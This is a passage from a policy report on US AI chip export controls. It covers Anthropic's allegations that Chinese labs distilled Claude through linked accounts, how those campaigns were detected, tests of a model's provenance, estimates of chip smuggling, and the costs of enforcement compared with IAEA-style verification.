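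The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would double-count some activity. The increase could also partly reflect better detection, since Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba as it investigated.

Collecting this much data is cheap compared with training a model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, which would cost about $3.8 million at an assumed price of $25 per million. Renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $140 million. Distillation does not replace the training run, but it adds little to the expense. Many buyers in China pay even less. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where resellers offer access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, partly by using free trial credits and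 selling customers' conversations to model developers.

### How Anthropic noticed

No single account needs to look unusual. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter average about 26 per account per day, which is normal for a programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts to one another. In DeepSeek's case, it saw identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It also compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It says these led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

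Timing helped too. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. One ordinary customer might switch that quickly, but hundreds of unrelated customers asking for the same narrow kinds of answer probably wouldn't all do so at once.

Some of the alleged copying was much less visible. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model, and saved at least some of those answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Because the questions came from real customers, their content would not have looked like a distillation campaign.

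A developer can also buy saved conversations from a reseller without querying Claude itself. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, but SenseTime had also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work, which gave Anthropic another way to find out. A more careful buyer would have left Anthropic with very little evidence.

An agency could not have seen most of this evidence without the companies. The requests travel encrypted to a private company's servers, where they mix with those of lawful customers. An intelligence service with access to a Chinese developer's computers could see the data arrive, but it would have to pick the right developer. Anthropic argues that AI providers can now see real-world threats that governments cannot, and this is true of distillation. The government therefore depends on companies that compete with the firms they accuse.

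### The replies, and Washington's response

None of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the time it covered the June accusation. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. He is right that it is common, and Anthropic agrees, but that does not address the allegation about false accounts and stolen payment cards.

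Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it has used the campaigns to argue for those controls. But its account is fairly detailed, and a company would take a risk by inventing evidence that its industry partners and the FBI could compare with their own.

The White House responded in April 2026 with a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which Fudan University (2026) links to the February accusations. The government promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that it promised only to explore measures. Two months later, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was among the companies the administration had held off adding to the Entity List. As Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar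 question for IPO*, existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. BIS therefore had no obvious violation to charge.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) highlighted the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies left detection to American companies, advising them to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share what they find.

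Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of American models to train its R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. These errors do not undermine Anthropic's account, which rests on its own logs. But a defence lawyer could use them to challenge the advisory, and they are a reason not to treat it as strong independent confirmation.

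### Tests of a model's origin

An agency that suspects copying could examine the suspect model itself. The best tests for stolen weights compare the model's weights directly with the original's. Training starts from random values that leave traces in the final weights, so two models trained separately should resemble each other no more than chance allows. Researchers also used such traces to link Chinese models to Blackwell chips.

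Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They measure how closely two models' weights match, then repeatedly shuffle one model's internal units and measure again. If the original match is far closer than the shuffled ones, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 published models, the test correctly identified every related pair. A thief could rearrange the weights to hide the match, so the researchers designed a second test that withstands some of these changes, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms.

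These tests need both sets of weights. The tester can download the suspect's weights if they have been published, but a company in Hangzhou that offers its model only online will not hand over the file. The tester must then rely on the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the models derived from another, and 90 to 95 percent of those it flagged were in fact derived. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

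Those figures would look worse if an agency screened models it had no reason to suspect. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 models are stolen copies, and a test finds 85 percent of the copies but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other models. The test would flag about four stolen copies and ten other models, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be stolen. A test like this is much more useful when the agency already suspects a particular model.

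Distillation is harder to prove from the finished model, because the copier's model has its own weights and perhaps a different design. Two models may give similar answers only because their developers trained them on the same public text, which now includes a great deal of writing by Claude and ChatGPT. If a model's output identifies it as Claude, that is some evidence of distillation, but the model could have learned this from text on the web.

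The owner can improve the evidence by planting a hidden statistical pattern in its model's answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on the marked text retains traces of the pattern. Even when only 5 percent of the training text was marked, they could detect it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. Altering answers for suspected distillers, as the agencies advise, could provide this kind of evidence as well as spoil the data, if companies recorded which accounts got which version. The owner has to plant the mark before the copying starts, and a copier could weaken it by rewriting the answers before training.

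A match alone cannot show who took the model, when, or whether they had permission. The models may also match because the owner and the suspect both started from the same published model. Prosecutors would need evidence such as Google's upload records or Anthropic's account data to connect the copy to a person. Before accusing anyone, an agency should also ask a laboratory independent of both companies to repeat the test, because the owner chooses which models to compare and has a stake in the result.

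## How much enforcement makes the controls meaningful?

No agency will catch every smuggled chip or stolen model, but the controls could still achieve their purpose. Some people say the controls work if diverted compute stays small compared with the lawful supply and the lead that the controls protect. Others would be satisfied if evasion were slow, expensive and unreliable. Arms control offers a stricter standard, "adequate verification", under which inspectors must find any violation large enough to matter, and find it early enough to respond.

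Chips smuggled past the American controls are a small share of the world's chips but a large share of China's. Some evidence suggests that smuggling has cost buyers little. The largest smuggling case suggests that detection comes too late to meet the arms control standard. The controls probably still slow Chinese AI, though nobody can say by how much.

### Small compared with what?

By one estimate, smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about a tenth of recently added computing power would imply roughly 2 million. In *America and China*, an essay published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency in November 2026, Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Based on those two figures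 for China, the United States would have roughly 8 to 14 million chips.

| Compared with | Chips | 140,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 0.7% |
| US total | 8 to 14 million | 1% to 2% |
| Chinese total | 1.1 to 2 million | 7% to 13% |
| One 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 440% |

The percentages are rough because the counts mix different chips and dates. The 2024 estimate included many older A100s, and converting it to H100 equivalents would reduce the last figure to about 320 percent. But the pattern would hold even if the errors were much larger. The world's chips could carry out about 630 runs of this size at once, so a leak of 0.16 percent of them is enough for one run.

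The chips also have to reach the same buyer. If 75 vendors each sell 130 chips a month to universities and small companies, nobody ends up with a cluster of 32,000. The danger comes from bulk schemes like the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why a leak like this doesn't necessarily defeat the controls. Export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more easily than a single training run. Smuggled chips might be enough to train one very good model, but not to run the experiments needed to develop it or to serve it to a few hundred million people.

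Smuggling looks more serious when measured against the American lead in chips. Suppose China has 1.5 million chips and the United States has seven times as many, or 10.5 million. If the Chinese total includes the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, the American lead would have been about 12 to 1 without smuggling. If it excludes them, the actual lead is only about 5 to 1. Either way, smuggling has substantially reduced the advantage the controls are supposed to protect.

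### How dear is evasion?

Published estimates of the premium on smuggled chips range from very little to about 100 percent. Delay adds to the cost because chips go out of date. If a chip has a useful life of four years and arrives six months late, its owner gets three and a half years of use. Each year of use then costs about 26 percent more than it costs a lawful buyer if the premium is 10 percent, and about 130 percent more if the premium is 100 percent.

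The cost of unreliable supply is harder to estimate. A developer planning a 30,000-chip cluster has to know the last 10,000 will arrive, and a smuggler can't promise that. Nvidia also says it provides no support for diverted products, so the buyer has to find someone else to repair them.

Buyers also won't pay much more to evade the controls than the nearest lawful alternative costs, because they would switch to it. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often lawfully rent H100s in Malaysia. Enforcement against smugglers could not have made compute expensive for that company, because it could rent more cheaply within the rules. BIS has now restricted large rentals, so Chinese chips will be the main alternative for many developers.

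Those chips are worse, but usable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a directory of data centres, gives figures for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling. An H100 in Nvidia's server draws about 1.3 kilowatts. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate the extra power use. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, and developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

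### How nuclear inspectors define enough

American officials used the phrase "adequate verification" in the 1970s while negotiating limits on Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known version of the idea in 1988, when he said that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. By this standard, a treaty could still be worth having if small violations went unnoticed.

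The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has quantified a similar idea. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
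|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Converting separated plutonium could take only days or weeks, while low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment first. The IAEA now adapts its inspections to each country, but it still uses these quantities.

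The IAEA spends about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, plus some voluntary contributions, and makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits. That is around €50,000 per visit, including the cameras, seals, laboratories and analysts in Vienna. BIS made half that number of end-use checks in 2023, but most were probably much simpler.

### A significant quantity of chips

A similar standard for chips needs an amount and a deadline. A reasonable first choice for the amount is 32,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For the deadline, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes that chips take about four months to go from sale to deployment. Three months of training would then produce a finished model seven months after the sale. An agency would have to notice the sale well before then to have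 any chance of interfering.

The alleged Super Micro scheme shows how difficult this would be. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that is about 28,000 of them, or nearly one significant quantity. On the seven-month schedule, a single buyer could have finished a run of almost 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-December. American officials inspected the alleged dummies on 19 December, and prosecutors announced charges the following March. Investigators may have known much earlier, but the public record doesn't show that anyone kept those servers from being used.

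Washington can't get chips back from China, so to stop a diversion it has to detect it while the servers are still in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, which may be only a few days. A three-month detection goal, like the one for spent nuclear fuel, would usually be too slow to stop the first shipment but would help to stop the next.

Chips suit this kind of accounting in some ways. Like plutonium, they come from few factories, and a violator needs a lot of them. They are easier to count than plutonium because each chip has its own serial number. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a bulk material, so small measurement errors can add up to several bombs' worth over a year.

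But the comparison fails in several ways. Plutonium stays useful for thousands of years, whereas a chip may be outdated in five, so delaying a chip buyer achieves more. Chips, unlike plutonium, can be used over a network. States that accept full safeguards must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors in, but no treaty gives BIS a register of chips or a right to inspect them. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed the same for decades, while the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling as developers find better methods.

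How much a quantity matters also depends on what the violator already has. Eight kilograms of plutonium matters so much because it could give a country its first bomb. China, however, already has many AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site alone has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If those chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks without any smuggled chips.

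The missile treaties are therefore a better model for China than the IAEA's rules, because the treaties dealt with a rival that already had the weapons. Under them, a violation mattered if it changed the balance. BIS could, for example, call a year's smuggling significant if it increased China's compute by a tenth, which is about 110,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents based on the totals above. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling for 2025 is 480,000. The lower quantity would still make sense for buyers who have few chips of their own, such as a weapons laboratory that can't get time on Huawei's machines.

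### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

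These statements are good evidence, partly because a company gains little by telling customers that its model is weaker than a rival's. But a shortage of chips is also a convenient excuse, and a developer that owned smuggled chips would have a strong reason to say it had too few.

More recent signs of a shortage are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's users began to run into limits on its chat service on 15 November 2026, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese laboratories keep growing when compute is scarce. It also found that the laboratories were releasing new models more slowly and turning to applications for growth. The new American restriction on remote access can't have directly caused DeepSeek's chat limits, because it took effect on 19 November. A jump in users could also have caused them.

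Cottier and Bye's data-centre comparison is more useful because it doesn't rely on self-reported difficulties. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much electricity the servers could use. They left out buildings with few cooling towers, which probably don't hold AI chips. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to roughly three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older type. Their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

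Horinger, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye think it will remain far behind Colossus 2 at least until then.

They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls. This is plausible for the chips, since the controls also restrict the machines and memory that Huawei needs to make them. The controls explain less of the difference in the size of the sites, because American companies also have far more to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' lack of compute to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80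 billion in 2025 alone.

### The same gap, cited by both sides

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three months to nine. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Wang puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be heading toward as much as nine months. The estimates compare different models on different tests, and all are hard to extend to models that American companies haven't released.

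Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese laboratories still trail American ones, even though they have excellent researchers and can read most of the same papers. Supporters think the gap would be smaller, or gone, if Chinese laboratories could buy as many chips as they wanted. Opponents point out that after four years of controls the gap is only a few months. Both arguments fit the evidence, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls.

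A simple calculation suggests that chips are only part of the explanation. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter each year, and a Chinese developer has one-seventh as much compute as its American rival. It would have to wait until the methods had improved sevenfold:

ln 7 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

The real gap seems to be at most about half of that. (The fourfold rate is invented, but a sixfold rate would still give 13 months.) Chinese developers may be catching up by training on American models' answers (distillation), by putting more of their compute into one model, or by using smuggled and rented chips that aren't counted in the totals. If distillation explains much of the catching up, a small gap is weak evidence against chip controls and better evidence that American companies are failing to protect their models.

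The next year may provide a better test. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were both clamping down on the methods Chinese developers had relied on. If the gap grows in 2027 while Chinese spending holds up, the supporters will have a stronger case, but it will be difficult to tell whether the chip rules or the distillation crackdown widened the gap.

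### Enforce harder, or live with the leaks?

Those who want more enforcement argue that the US lead is large enough to protect but could disappear. CNAS (2025) recommends stronger enforcement, technical measures and work with allies. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because the United States tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. In the other, the United States did not do this, and China is competitive near the frontier. These scenarios are not forecasts, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the first. The case for more enforcement has gained support from both parties in Congress since the Megaspeed reports, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

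The best reason to enforce harder may be that it is cheap. BIS's enforcement arm cost about $350,000 per position in 2025, so the 290 extra agents in the 2027 budget request would cost roughly $100 million a year. If they stopped a tenth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the government would pay about $2,100 for each H100-equivalent it kept out of China, compared with a market price of $18,000. Nobody knows whether they would stop a tenth, but they could stop far less and still be worth the money to someone who thinks the controls matter at all.

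RAND's researcher, by contrast, argues that the controls already work despite the leaks. In this view, they are not an absolute barrier, but the costs they impose have "substantially slowed China's progress". Forecasts of chip production support this view. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. A longer Epoch AI report on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That makes Nvidia's output about 100 times as large. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

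This is a strong reason not to despair about the controls, but it does little to justify leaving enforcement as it is, because smuggled Nvidia chips don't depend on Huawei's memory supply. RAND published its analysis in May 2025, before the Super Micro charges, and also criticized officials for repeatedly acting too late.

### Lost sales, Chinese chips and tracked exports

Critics of the controls worry more about the long run. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and each developer that does so improves the software for the next. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are beginning to train them. On 17 November 2026, the day SenseTime released a new model, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to run it, according to Chen (2026) in *Chinese chipmakers,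 AI model companies urged to join hands*, a report for the state newspaper Global Times. The model's name, SenseNova Loop-9B, suggests it has only about 9 billion parameters, and running a small model is much easier than training a large one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

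The controls also cost American companies money, mainly through Nvidia's lost sales in China. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress not to harm the chip industry through the annual defence bill. CSIS warns that tracking requirements could drive away customers elsewhere, and compares them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government access to encrypted communications. Foreign companies pointed to the chip to advertise their own products as more private. Another CSIS commentary, *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, says the restrictions "might buy time" but are no substitute for research and talent.

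Whether the substitution argument holds for the next few years depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, blocking Nvidia's sales doesn't increase Huawei's, and letting Nvidia back in would add to China's total supply of chips. Epoch AI's work on memory suggests that supply is the limit for now. The argument becomes stronger as Chinese factories expand, because Huawei will then need customers and mature software. But Beijing would probably have backed its own chipmakers even without the controls, so the controls are not responsible for all of that progress.

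Another option is to allow more sales and check what happens to the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if buyers could prove how they used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. CSIS proposes faster access for customers who volunteer for verification. This approach is attractive for a Malaysian data centre with lawful customers. Sales to China would require much more from the technology, because the exporter would need evidence of how the chips were used, and the tools to provide it are still in the laboratory.

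A generous licensing policy could also weaken the controls more than smuggling has, and no number of enforcement agents could make up for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would also be more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

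Governments can track chips without loosening restrictions on their sale. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) supports both location checks and strong controls on the best chips. She argues that even imperfect tracking would make evasion harder, more expensive and more likely to be detected.

### What inspectors and hardware checks cost

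Location checks are cheap to run. The network of landmark servers described earlier would cost as much each year as 7 to 36 BIS enforcement staff, at $350,000 per position. It could check a million chips every day, which no team of that size could do, and could raise an alert within hours of a change in a chip's location.

Inspectors cost more per chip, but they can open boxes. The IAEA spends an average of €50,000 per visit, which gives a rough idea of what a serious programme would cost. At that rate, random visits to 100 data centres and warehouses a year would cost about €5 million, much less than 290 new agents. The actual cost might be higher because the visits would be unannounced and inspectors would have to switch on servers, or lower because the office wouldn't need a nuclear laboratory.

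| Option | Approximate yearly cost | Best at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million | Connected chips that move or disappear |
| 100 random site visits | €5 million | Dummies and boxed chips |
| 290 more BIS agents | $100 million | Brokers, payments and front companies |

The first two together would cost less than a tenth of BIS's 2026 budget of $235 million. Neither would lead to a prosecution without agents to trace the payments, and CSIS argues that chip mandates can't replace this intelligence work.

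The hardware option stays cheap only if chipmakers can comply with the law using features their chips already have. According to CSIS, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and major changes usually take two to three years. If Congress required new circuits instead of new firmware, the first chips with those circuits might not ship until 2029, and the millions already sold would remain unprotected.
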